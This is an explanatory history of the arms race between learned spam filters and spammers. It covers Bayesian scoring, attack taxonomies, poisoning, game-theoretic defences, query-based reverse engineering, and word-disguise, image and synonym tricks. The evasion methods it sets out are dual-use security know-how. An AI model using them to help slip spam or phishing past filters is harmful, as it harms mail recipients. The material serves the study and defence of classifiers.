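# Spam filter evasion and poisoning: the first arms race over a learned classifier

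## How a learning spam filter scores a message

A spam filter sorts incoming email into spam, meaning unwanted bulk mail, and ham, the legitimate mail it should let through. SpamBayes' *Project documentation* counts as ham anything that isn't unsolicited bulk email, so ham can include mail the recipient doesn't want. Early filters followed rules written by hand. From about 2002, many filters instead learned which words and other traits distinguish spam from ham, using messages that someone had already labelled. Professional spammers studied these filters. They disguised telltale words, padded their messages with innocent text, and found ways to corrupt the examples and user votes that the filters learned from. Filter builders responded, and the contest has continued in some form ever since.

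Spam filtering is an example of adversarial classification, the problem of sorting inputs into classes when someone deliberately changes the inputs to cause errors. Understanding most attacks on mail filters requires knowing how the filters compute a score, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

### From written rules to labelled mail

A typical hand-written rule blocked any message whose body contained "be over 21". Microsoft Outlook 2000 shipped with 58 such patterns. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) tested them on 1,099 messages from one researcher's mailbox. The patterns caught 53% of the spam, and about one in twenty of the messages they blocked was legitimate. A filter trained on part of the same mailbox and tested on the rest caught 84% of the spam, and about the same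 share of the messages it blocked was legitimate.

Rules also needed constant upkeep, because the products and phrases in spam kept changing. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues made this criticism in their 1998 paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, and added that users had to know how to write good rules and that a rule usually gave only a yes or no, with no degree of confidence. They instead trained a classifier on labelled mail, using the 500 features that best separated junk from legitimate messages. They chose these from all the words in the mail, about 35 phrases and 20 other features, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu. On 251 test messages that arrived after the training mail, the classifier with the full set of features caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate messages.

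Their more realistic trial went less well. It covered all the mail one user received in a week, including messages people read once and throw away. The filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of those three was a junk message that somebody had forwarded to the user with the opening line "Check out this spam..."

The approach became popular only after August 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham published *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002). He had spent six months writing rules before trying word statistics. Looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false alarms, but the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. Word statistics worked better immediately and revealed evidence he would never have thought of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as good a sign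 of spam as any pornographic term. Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocking no legitimate mail, though he trained and tested the filter on his own mail. In an interview that USENIX, an association of computing professionals, later published, he said that earlier Bayesian filters had worked badly enough to put people off, and that his contribution was a version that worked.

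### Adding up the evidence

A learning spam filter first splits a message into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of the header. A Bayesian filter then scores the message by combining how often each token appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail (ham).

Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a message is spam as the prior odds (how common spam is to begin with) multiplied by a ratio: the probability of seeing this message among spam, divided by the probability of seeing it among ham. Nobody can estimate that ratio directly, since almost every message is new. The "naive" step in naive Bayes is to assume that, within each class, tokens turn up independently of one another. The probability of the whole message then becomes a product of token probabilities, each of which is easy to estimate by counting. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

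log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(ham)] + Σ log [P(w | spam) / P(w | ham)]

where w runs over the tokens. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), point out that this reduces the filter to a list of weights and a threshold. A token more common in spam has a positive weight, and a token more common in ham has a negative one. If the total exceeds the threshold, the filter calls the message spam.

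Suppose a filter has trained on 3,000 spam and 2,000 ham messages, and this arrives:

> Cheap pills, order today

The counts below are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones.

| Token | Share of spam containing it | Share of ham containing it | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 12% | 1% | 12 | +2.5 |
| pills | 8% | 0.2% | 40 | +3.7 |
| order | 15% | 5% | 3 | +1.1 |
| today | 6% | 12% | 0.5 | −0.7 |

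The prior odds are 3,000 to 2,000, or 1.5, which adds 0.4. The total is 7.0. In plain odds that is 1.5 × 12 × 40 × 3 × 0.5, or 1,080 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. (Many versions also add a small term for every word that a message lacks. The example leaves those out.)

The word "pills" contributes more than half of the total, and "today" reduces it. A spammer can therefore lower the total by removing words like "pills" or adding words like "today".

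Apart from a few adjustments, Graham's formula is naive Bayes with even prior odds. He gave each token a spam probability p and used the fifteen tokens whose p was furthest from a neutral 0.5. The message's score was the product of the p's divided by the sum of that product and the product of the (1 − p)'s. His adjustments mostly protected ham from being marked as spam. He counted every appearance in ham twice, and he kept each p between 0.01 and 0.99 so that no single token could decide the result. He gave tokens the filter had not seen before a p of 0.4, reasoning that spam tends to use familiar words.

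The independence assumption is false. A message that contains "sex" is more likely than most to also contain "porn", but the sum counts both words in full, as if they were independent evidence. The score therefore usually classifies the message correctly but greatly overstates the certainty.

### The SpamBayes version

Python programmers started SpamBayes, an open-source filter, within weeks of Graham's essay. The best-known experiments on corrupting a filter's training later targeted it. Its developers thought Graham's way of combining tokens was overconfident. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, it scored nearly every message close to 0 or close to 1, including the ones it got wrong. The solution came largely from Gary Robinson, who ran a software company. His *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (2003) describes the method.

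Each token first gets a raw score. Let b(w) be the share of spam messages that contain token w, and g(w) the share of ham messages that do. Then

p(w) = b(w) / (b(w) + g(w))

This approximates the chance that a message containing w is spam if half of all mail is spam. Robinson deliberately left out the prior so that a message would not look worse merely because its recipient gets a lot of junk.

Raw scores are unreliable for rare tokens. A word that has appeared once, in a spam, has p(w) = 1, which is absurd as a forecast. So the filter pulls each score toward a prior guess x, with a strength s:

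f(w) = (s·x + n·p(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the token. Robinson suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5, which amounts to starting each word's count with half a spam message and half a ham message. The word seen once in spam now scores 0.75, and a word never seen at all scores 0.5. The scores of common words hardly change. In the example, "cheap", "pills", "order" and "today" now score 0.92, 0.97, 0.75 and 0.33.

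*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes how SpamBayes then picks the most telling tokens. The filter uses at most 150 tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any with scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

To combine them it uses a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate significance tests. If n scores were independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, then −2 times the sum of their logarithms would follow a known curve, the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The filter computes how surprising the actual scores would be under that assumption, once in each direction:

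H = 1 − C(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − C(−2 Σ ln (1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

C is the cumulative chi-square distribution. H drops toward 0 when a message has many strongly ham-like tokens, and S drops toward 0 when it has many strongly spam-like ones. The final score, I, therefore runs from 0 for ham to 1 for spam. By default, SpamBayes labels a score up to 0.15 as ham, a score above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure".

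For "Cheap pills, order today" the two sums come to 2.99 and 15.96. With four tokens, and so eight degrees of freedom, H is 0.94, S is 0.04 and I is 0.95. The message still counts as spam, but it exceeds the threshold by far less than the 99.9% from naive Bayes would suggest, because four words are not much evidence.

The two methods differ more when the evidence conflicts. Robinson's example is a friend forwarding a spam during a conversation about spam, much like the message that tripped the 1998 filter. Such a message has many strong tokens on both sides, so H and S both fall almost to zero and I is near 0.5. Naive Bayes would add up the evidence and report near certainty for whichever side was ahead.

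Robinson says that H and S are not real probabilities, since the assumption behind them is known from the start to be false. His method beat naive Bayes in the project's tests, but he says its handling of dependent words is only one possible reason.

### What an error costs

A filter can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is ham marked as spam, and a false negative is spam let through. Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more ham.

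Blocking a legitimate message is much worse than letting a spam through. A missed spam takes a second or so to delete, while a blocked message may be a job offer that its recipient never sees. Graham thought a lost message was ten times worse than a spam for most users. He also noticed that the danger of losing a message grows as filters improve, because people stop checking the spam folder when nearly everything in it is spam.

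Androutsopoulos and colleagues expressed the imbalance as a number, λ, for how many missed spams are as bad as one blocked ham. The filter should block a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed λ, or equivalently if the probability exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Sahami and colleagues had set that probability at 99.9%, which makes λ 999, while a setting of 90% makes it 9. On the logarithmic scale of the worked example, the two thresholds are 6.9 and 2.2. The pills message, at 7.0, barely exceeds the higher one. One more word as mildly innocent as "today" would get it into the inbox, whereas at the lower threshold it would take seven such words. A filter that is careful with ham is therefore easier to evade, and there is no obvious way around this.

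The same group proposed a test of whether a filter is worth having at all, the total cost ratio:

TCR = number of spams / (λ × false positives + false negatives)

If the ratio is below 1, the user would do better with no filter. The one-week trial from 1998 had 45 spam messages, 3 false positives and 9 false negatives. With λ at 9 the ratio is 1.25, a modest gain. With λ at 999 it is about 0.015, far worse than using no filter, almost entirely because of the three false positives. On the mailbox of 1,099 messages, neither the trained filter nor the Outlook patterns scored above 1 with λ at 999. In a companion test, described in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues mixed spam with the archive of a linguistics mailing list. There the filter scored above 1 with λ at 999 only when it used one particular number of word features and all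 of the training data.

These figures look poor at a λ of 999, which describes a filter that deletes what it blocks, and few people would run one that way. A false positive does less harm if the message goes to a spam folder or is labelled "unsure". Meyer, in *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes* (2005), says that between one and five percent of a typical user's mail ended up as unsure, little enough that people would look through it. Meyer also attributes the lopsided thresholds (the lower one was then 0.20) to an aversion to false positives. The label is useful only within limits, because a filter that marks everything unsure saves no time. Nelson and colleagues count ham marked unsure as nearly as bad as ham marked spam.

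### Why filters must keep learning

The filter estimates every weight from old mail, so it works to the extent that new mail resembles the old. Spam drifts over time, and spammers also change it deliberately. If the pills message arrives as "Cheap p1lls", the filter has no data on the new token, and the naive Bayes total drops from 7.0 to 3.3. Graham expected retraining to make this trick backfire. Hardly anyone writes "p1lls" in legitimate mail, so once the filter has trained on a few examples, the misspelling becomes stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling was. In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining also made adding innocent words less effective, especially when they duplicated the newest examples to increase their weight.

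Retraining takes some care. Several early SpamBayes users trained the filter on new spam and old ham, and it soon learned to treat messages with 2001 in the date line as ham.

When a filter retrains every week on the mail it received, it learns partly from text that spammers wrote. Spammers can therefore write messages to influence the filter's next set of weights.

### Sorting the attacks

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sort attacks by asking three separate questions.

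- Does the attacker influence what the filter learns? A *causative* attack does. An *exploratory* attack leaves the trained filter alone and exploits the mistakes it already makes.
- Which error does the attacker want? An *integrity* attack aims at false negatives, so that spam gets in. An *availability* attack denies people the use of their mail, usually through false positives.
- How particular is the attacker? A *targeted* attack concerns one message or one victim, and an *indiscriminate* attack will settle for any of a broad class.

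That makes eight combinations, and spam can supply an example of each.

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, targeted | A sender rewrites "Cheap pills, order today" until that one advertisement gets past. | A sender puts one person's address on a spam run as the supposed author, and bounces and angry replies bury that person's inbox. |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | A sender alters many different advertisements and goes with whichever get past. | The sender does the same to any of several inboxes at an organisation. |
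| Causative, targeted | Before a campaign, a sender mails harmless text containing the words of one coming advertisement, so that the filter learns them as ham. | A sender fills spam with the likely words of a competitor's bid, so that the filter learns to block the bid. |
| Causative, indiscriminate | The harmless text prepares the way for a whole family of advertisements, any of which will do. | A sender fills spam with an entire dictionary, so that ordinary mail comes to look like spam. |

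*Evasion* means changing a message so that an already trained filter misjudges it. It corresponds to the exploratory integrity attacks in the table. *Poisoning* means corrupting the examples or labels that a filter learns from, so that the filter itself changes. It includes all the causative attacks.

Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of any system, and they suspect that someone who only wants to cause disruption has easier ways to do it. Their own example, the flood of bounces, hardly involves the filter's weights. Causative integrity attacks are hard to carry out. One of their illustrations shuffles the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into the decoy "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts single words cannot tell the two apart, so training on the decoy as ham would help the pitch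 get through. But the filter has to retrain on the decoy before the campaign starts, and it is hard to lower the spam score of a word that has long appeared in spam. The decoy must also be labeled ham. Nelson and colleagues assumed in their experiments that an attacker's mail is always labeled spam, which rules this attack out and leaves the two causative availability cells.

### The conflict in outline

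Researchers had described trained filters by 1998, and the filters became popular after August 2002. That December Graham counted more than thirty, including ones from Apple and MSN. Spammers were already disguising their text. ;login:'s report *2003 MIT Spam Conference* (2003) describes messages that a mail program would display properly but that were gibberish to most filters, and that October the trade article *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) listed "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe" as the spammers' answer to keyword rules. Lowd and Meek measured the effect of adding innocent words in 2005, and in 2008 Nelson and colleagues made SpamBayes useless by controlling 1% of its training mail. By then, large providers were scoring the sender as well as the text. Disguised words still work against a filter that doesn't clean up the text first. In October 2025 *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional,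 LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reported that altered spellings cut one simple phishing detector's accuracy from 89% to 2%, and that cleaning up the text restored it to 84%. Two months later *VBSF* (2025) proposed a filter that reads the message as it appears on screen, which the 2003 conference report had recommended.

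## Classification against an opponent who adapts

In adversarial classification, the inputs change in response to the classifier. A spammer, for example, works out what a filter blocks and sends something else. Trained filters also make mistakes because people mislabel mail and because the subjects of mail change with the news.

### Noise, drift and opponents

One subscriber may mark a shop's newsletter as spam while another marks it as ham. Random classification noise, a common model of such mistakes, flips each label with the same probability, whatever the message contains. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) classes this noise as "benign" because it affects all examples in the same way. With enough mail the mistakes tend to cancel out, and for some families of rules a learner can tolerate any rate of flips below one half.

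Errors that an opponent picks do far more damage. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, imagined an opponent with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learner, who replaces a fraction β of the training examples with anything at all. They proved that, for almost any family of rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε unless

β < ε / (1 + ε)

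A filter that must be right 90% of the time can tolerate at most about 9% bad examples, however much mail it trains on. In the proof of this limit, the opponent chooses the bad examples so that two different rules produce identical training data, leaving the learner to guess between them.

Drift is a change in the mail that has nothing to do with the filter. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, gives the example of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", which sellers advertised heavily by spam in April 2003. The campaign soon died down, and few of its distinctive words helped identify spam afterwards. The word "christmas" also surges late in the year for reasons unrelated to filtering. But spammers began writing "v.ia.g.ra" because filters were detecting the ordinary spelling.

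Retraining lets a filter catch up with both the playing cards and "v.ia.g.ra", but it then gives the spammer a reason to change the spelling again. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) point out in *Adversarial Classification* that methods for handling drift allow the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier.

### A game with prices

Their solution was to treat filtering as a game in which both sides have costs and gains. The spammer gains when a spam gets through and pays for every change to the message, because a disguised advertisement may sell less or cost more to send. The filter gains from correct verdicts and loses from errors, above all from blocking ham. (The general version also charges the filter for each feature it measures, but looking up another word costs next to nothing.)

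Dalvi and colleagues mainly studied a single round. The filter trains an ordinary naive Bayes model on untampered mail. The spammer makes the best possible response to that model, and the filter then adjusts its decision rule to account for the response.

The spammer's problem is to find the cheapest set of changes that gets the message below the threshold:

minimise Σ cost of each change, subject to Σ drop in log odds ≥ gap

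The gap is the distance between the message's total and the threshold. "Cheap pills, order today" had a total of 7.0, and with λ at 9 the threshold was 2.2, so the gap is 4.8. Suppose the spammer has these options, with invented prices:

| Change | Lowers the total by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "pills" with "tablets" | 3.0 | 3 |
| Replace "cheap" with "affordable" | 1.5 | 3 |
| Add one mildly innocent word | 0.7 | 1 |

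Adding seven words would work, at a cost of 7. Making both replacements costs 6 but lowers the total by only 4.5, which isn't enough. The lowest-cost set of changes that works is to replace "pills" and add three words, which also costs 6 but lowers the total by 5.1. The spammer makes these changes only if getting the message through is worth more than 6.

This is a version of the knapsack problem, for which an exact solution is hard to find when there are many options. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the log odds to fixed steps so they could quickly build the answer from solutions to smaller problems. If the spammer can only add words, and each takes the same effort to add, the spammer can simply start with the most ham-like word and work down the list.

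The filter's adjustment starts from the fact that senders of ham don't disguise their mail. Only one quantity in Bayes' theorem has to change, the probability of seeing a message x′ among spam. The new value is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) + I(x′) · P(x′ | spam)

The sum runs over every original spam x whose easiest disguise is x′. The factor I(x′) is 1 if a spammer would have sent x′ unchanged, either because it already passes the filter or because no disguise is worth the effort, and 0 otherwise. The filter replaces the old probability with this one and picks the verdict with the higher expected payoff.

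The disguised pills message has a total of 1.9, so the ordinary filter lets it through. The adjusted filter adds the probability of the original pills message and of any other advertisement that would have ended up as the same text, which can be enough to block it. The adjusted filter therefore treats a message as suspicious if it only just passes and is one or two easy changes away from obvious spam.

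Checking every possible original is infeasible. But Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the easiest disguise for some spam message, it is also the easiest disguise for a version of that message with some of the changes already made. The filter can therefore compute a lower bound on the sum from the messages one change away from x′. This bound worked well enough in their experiments.

### What the adjustment achieved

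Dalvi and colleagues used two collections of mail. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages, all about conferences or jobs, and 789 spams. They gave the spammer a gain of 20 for each spam that got through. They tried three kinds of disguise: adding up to 20 words, adding words totalling up to 200 characters, and replacing up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database.

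The table shows how many of the 481 Ling-Spam spams each filter missed, at two settings of the penalty for blocking a legitimate message.

| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter, penalty 10 | Adjusted filter, penalty 10 | Ordinary filter, penalty 1,000 | Adjusted filter, penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not reported | 165 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 | 481 | 164 |
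| Added words, priced by length | 477 | 94 | 477 | 165 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

Adding twenty well-chosen words got every spam past the ordinary filter. The adjustment undid almost all of the damage from added words and about three-quarters of the damage from synonyms, without blocking more legitimate mail. The adjusted filter blocked one legitimate message in a single setting and none in the others, while the ordinary filter blocked one or two in every setting. On Email-Data, where more than half the mail is spam, the attacks pushed the ordinary filter's average payoff below zero.

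The game didn't settle when the two sides kept playing. In the version with added words, the spammer used the most ham-like words available, and the next filter learned that those words appeared in spam. When the spammer stopped using them, they became evidence of ham again, and a round later the spammer went back to them. The filter's payoff alternated between two values indefinitely, although the adjusted filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

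### What the game takes for granted

These results depend on the strong assumptions that each side knows all of the other's costs and gains, and that the spammer knows every weight in the filter. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this was unlikely in practice, but thought each side could usually make a rough guess. They also assumed that nobody had tampered with the training mail, so their analysis excludes poisoning.

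The most troublesome assumption is that the spammer doesn't know about the adjustment. Suppose a message looks like plain spam and the spammer could easily disguise it. The factor I is 0, because the assumed spammer would never have sent it in that form. No other spam would be turned into this message either, since a disguise always passes the ordinary filter and this message wouldn't. Its probability among spam is therefore zero, and the adjusted filter delivers it if it follows the formula literally. Dalvi and colleagues noticed that this helped some ham that looked like spam get through, but it would also let through an undisguised advertisement. Every spam in their main tests had first been modified by the optimal attacker, so the impressive figures don't cover a spammer who changes nothing. Even in the repeated game, the spammer kept treating the filter as naive Bayes.

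Later researchers replaced the single round with games that have a proven equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2018) point out that these proofs still assume that each player knows everything about the other. They also doubt that real attackers have the goals the equations assign them, since the contest has no agreed rules.

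### Finding a way through with test messages

A year after the original game, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and replaced it with an attacker who learns by testing the filter. This attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can open an account behind the filter, mail test messages to it and see which arrive. Lowd and Meek named the attacker's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The attacker has to find a message that passes and serves the spammer nearly as well as the best message that would pass, using a number of tests that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. This doesn't require reconstructing the filter, despite the task's name.

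Lowd and Meek proved that this is possible against linear classifiers, which add up weights as naive Bayes does. The easier case is when features can take any numerical value. The attacker starts from the blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match the passing one, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have nonzero weight. The attacker then adjusts it in ever smaller steps to find a message almost exactly on the threshold. From there, the attacker changes each of the other features until the verdict flips again, which gives that feature's weight relative to the first. If the cost of each change is proportional to its size, the attacker can get as close as desired to the lowest-cost disguise by changing only the feature with the most weight relative to its cost.

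A spam filter usually records only whether each word is present or absent, which makes its weights much harder to recover. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The attacker doesn't need the weights if all changes to the message are equally undesirable to the attacker. The attacker starts from the legitimate message and lists every way it differs from the ideal advertisement. The next step is to try undoing one difference, or replacing two differences with a single new one, and to keep any result that still passes the filter.

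When no such step works, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more than the current message's two least useful changes combined, and the attacker would have found that replacement.

To test this on mail, Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the attacker could choose only from lists of ordinary English words. Over half the time, the attack changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed, and the worst attack changed 50% more, well within the guaranteed factor of two. With a list of 1,000 common words, the typical attack changed 34 words to pass the naive Bayes filter and 12 to pass the maximum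 entropy filter.

The median attack took about 25,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 10,000 against the maximum entropy model. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the medians rose to 261,000 and 119,000. These figures exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against the maximum entropy model that couldn't start because the attacker found no single word that changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyze rather than to use few messages, and the attacks in their companion paper on innocent words needed far fewer. They also set the filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, which probably made them harder to pass than more cautious filters, though the volunteers' inconsistent labelling inflated that figure.

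After the experiment, the perfect-knowledge assumption looks less unrealistic than Lowd and Meek suggested. An attacker who knew none of the weights did nearly as well as one who knew them all, so keeping the weights secret mostly just slows a spammer down. The proofs don't cover the adjusted filter from the 2004 game, which isn't linear. Still, an attacker would naturally test the undisguised advertisement first, and a filter that followed the formula literally would often deliver it. Lowd and Meek also left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still be useful after its next retraining.

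### Was spam first?

Biggio and Roli date research on attacks against machine learning to these two papers, correcting a common belief that it began in 2014, when researchers showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could fool deep neural networks. They also mention an earlier case in which fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material fooled recognition systems, so the first papers on such attacks were not necessarily about the first attacks.

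The earlier arms race over computer viruses did not involve a learned classifier, because researchers wrote the scanners' signatures by hand. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how early scanners searched programs for a signature, a string of bytes found in every copy of a virus. Virus writers encrypted the body of the virus, so researchers took signatures from the short routine that decrypted it. Polymorphic viruses then generated a new routine for every infection. Scanners responded by running suspect programs inside a simulated computer until the virus had decrypted itself.

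The same objection applies to network intrusion detection, which watches traffic for signs of an attack. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested four popular commercial systems and found all of them vulnerable to every class of attack they tried. One attack sent extra packets that the monitor accepted but the target computer discarded, so the two received different text. Most commercial systems of the time searched that text for fixed strings. Kearns and Li studied a learner facing an opponent, but only in theory, and the practical problems they had in mind were faulty teachers and unreliable communications equipment.

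Two learned systems are harder to dismiss. *Neural networks for computer virus recognition* (1996) reports that IBM distributed a neural network to millions of PC users in its antivirus software. The network detected boot sector viruses, which were about 5% of known viruses but caused nearly 90% of incidents. It was a widely deployed learned classifier that virus writers worked against, but the evasion techniques Nachenberg records were responses to signatures, and he describes the viruses as causing damage and mischief rather than making money.

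FICO's neural network, Falcon, began checking card payments in 1992, according to the company's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reports that one card issuer using Falcon cut some kinds of loss by as much as half. Mellon Bank, using a rival network, was catching four frauds a day, 28 times its earlier rate. Fawcett notes that fraud analysts saw criminals develop more sophisticated techniques as security improved.

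Spam filtering seems to have been the first case in which paid opponents adapted to a widely deployed learned classifier in public, where outsiders could study both sides. The fraud detector Falcon was a widely deployed learned classifier with paid opponents a decade earlier, but Fawcett knew of no public dataset of real fraudulent transactions, since companies kept those records to themselves. Anyone with an email address could collect spam and see what the spammers were trying.

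## Disguising words so the filter misreads them

A spammer can disguise words that a filter treats as signs of spam without changing how the advertisement looks to its reader. A tokenization attack evades a filter by making it split the message into tokens that differ from the words a human reads. This is possible because a mail program displays the rendered message, while a filter usually works from the underlying code. In *Can spammers easily sneak through the SpamBayes filter?*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, skip (2007) explained that the filter works on a plain stream of words, not on the message as a mail program renders it.

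John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, read a great deal of spam to improve it and began cataloguing the tricks he found. *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) described eleven. By August 2006 he had 55, according to *SPUTR* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), though some had other purposes, such as adding innocent words or reporting back that someone had opened the message. The tokenization attacks differ in which stage of the filter's reading they disrupt.

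| Stage | Trick | The reader sees | A simple filter gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding the text | A JavaScript program writes the message when it opens | An advertisement | Percent signs and digits |
| Reading the HTML | `milli<!-- xe64 -->onaire` | millionaire | "milli", "xe64", "onaire" |
| Following the layout | A table holds the text in vertical strips | Obtain a | "O", "bta", "in", "a", far apart |
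| Splitting text into words | M O R T G A G E | MORTGAGE | Eight single letters |
| Looking up each word | V1DE0 T4PE | VIDEO TAPE | Two unknown words |
| Finding any text at all | The whole message is a picture | An advertisement | An image tag and a web address |

A later version of the HTML trick split words with an image of zero width, which left no visible gap.

Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, analysed 28 million spams that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004. About 80% contained some trick. One in five used simple spacing, punctuation or accents, and one in ten obscured a web address. But HTML comments became less common over that period, and the share of spam with no tricks rose. Graham-Cumming attributed this to some spammers realising that the tricks made their mail easier to spot.

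### What a disguise gains, and for how long

Suppose a spammer changes the running example to "Cheap p1lls, order today", and the SpamBayes filter has never seen "p1lls". SpamBayes treats the unknown token as neutral and ignores it, leaving "cheap", "order" and "today". The two sums become 2.93 and 8.68, which makes H 0.82 and S 0.19. The final score drops from 0.95 to 0.81, so the filter marks the message "unsure" instead of spam.

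The gain disappears as the filter trains on copies of the new spelling. The table assumes that no legitimate message contains "p1lls" and that the scores of the other words stay the same.

| Training spams with "p1lls" | Score of "p1lls" | Score of the message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 (unsure) |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 (unsure) |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 (spam) |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.95 (spam) |

By the twentieth example "p1lls" is slightly stronger evidence than "pills".

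Real filters also treated disguised words as evidence of spam. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. Much of his legitimate mail was about spam and mentioned Viagra, so he expected a smaller difference for most people. Breaking words up failed too, because legitimate mail rarely contains the fragments. A lone S in a subject line scored 0.9427. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, gave the same reason why most simple attacks fail.

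A spammer can keep inventing spellings, though. Bratko (2006), in *Fighting spam with data compression models*, cites a count of more than 1.3 sextillion legible ways to write "viagra". Sharma and Lewis, of the email security company Proofpoint, pointed out that a filter can add a new spelling only after it has appeared in spam, so the filter always lags. Graham thought the lag was too short to help spammers, since a spammer would have to be the first to use nearly every misspelling in a message. His argument is good for a long sales pitch but weaker for a four-word message like this one, where one new spelling is enough to change the filter's verdict.

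### Text in pictures

Putting the words in a picture removes them from the code altogether. *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) cites figures from the security company IronPort, according to which image spam grew from 1% of all spam in June 2005 to 16% a year later. Graham-Cumming thought spammers had moved to images because filters could by then easily detect disguised text.

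Filters responded with optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts text from images, and with fingerprints of known spam images. Spammers then cut images into random rectangles that the HTML put back together, drew lines across the letters, and scattered random pixels so that every copy had a different fingerprint. Some used fonts too distorted for OCR to read, but people could hardly read them either, and that trick seems to have died out.

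In August 2006 spammers began using animated images. These showed frames of noise for a few milliseconds before and after the advertisement, which stayed on screen much longer, so a filter could find the advertisement by picking the frame with the longest display time. Spammers then divided the advertisement's pixels at random between two transparent frames, so that neither was readable alone. The developers of an OCR add-on for SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, reported that the add-on could merge the frames and read the result.

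Many filters could detect spam without reading the text in the picture, because vendors also checked the picture's colour palette, its compression ratio and whether it was animated. Elaborately disguised images were easy to recognise as disguised, just as "V1agra" was.

### Synonyms

Replacing a suspicious word with an ordinary synonym leaves no odd spelling or code for the filter to learn. This is not a tokenization attack, since the filter processes the same words that the recipient reads. The synonym attack in Dalvi and colleagues' game assumed that the spammer knew every weight in the filter. In 2007 Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, tried the attack without that knowledge. They trained their own copy of SpamAssassin on about 18,000 spams and 12,000 legitimate messages from public archives and used its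 word scores to guess which words other filters would treat as signs of spam.

Their program used WordNet to look up each word with a spam probability above 60%. Other software identified the word's part of speech and likely meaning, and the program then chose the synonym with the lowest spam probability. One version also swapped look-alike characters into very suspicious words that had no better synonym. The researchers sent 100 spams from May 2007 through three filters and counted how many got past.

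| Version of the message | SpamAssassin | DSPAM | Gmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Synonyms | 31 | 53 | 23 |
| Synonyms and look-alike characters | 32 | 56 | 23 |

The attack more than doubled the spam that DSPAM missed, because DSPAM relied mostly on word statistics. SpamAssassin was affected much less because it also checked links against lists of known spam sites, and a single link to a listed site could add 10 points to a message's score when 5 were enough to block it. The attack did weaken SpamAssassin's Bayesian component, which gave its highest spam score to 30% of messages before the attack and 2% after both kinds of change.

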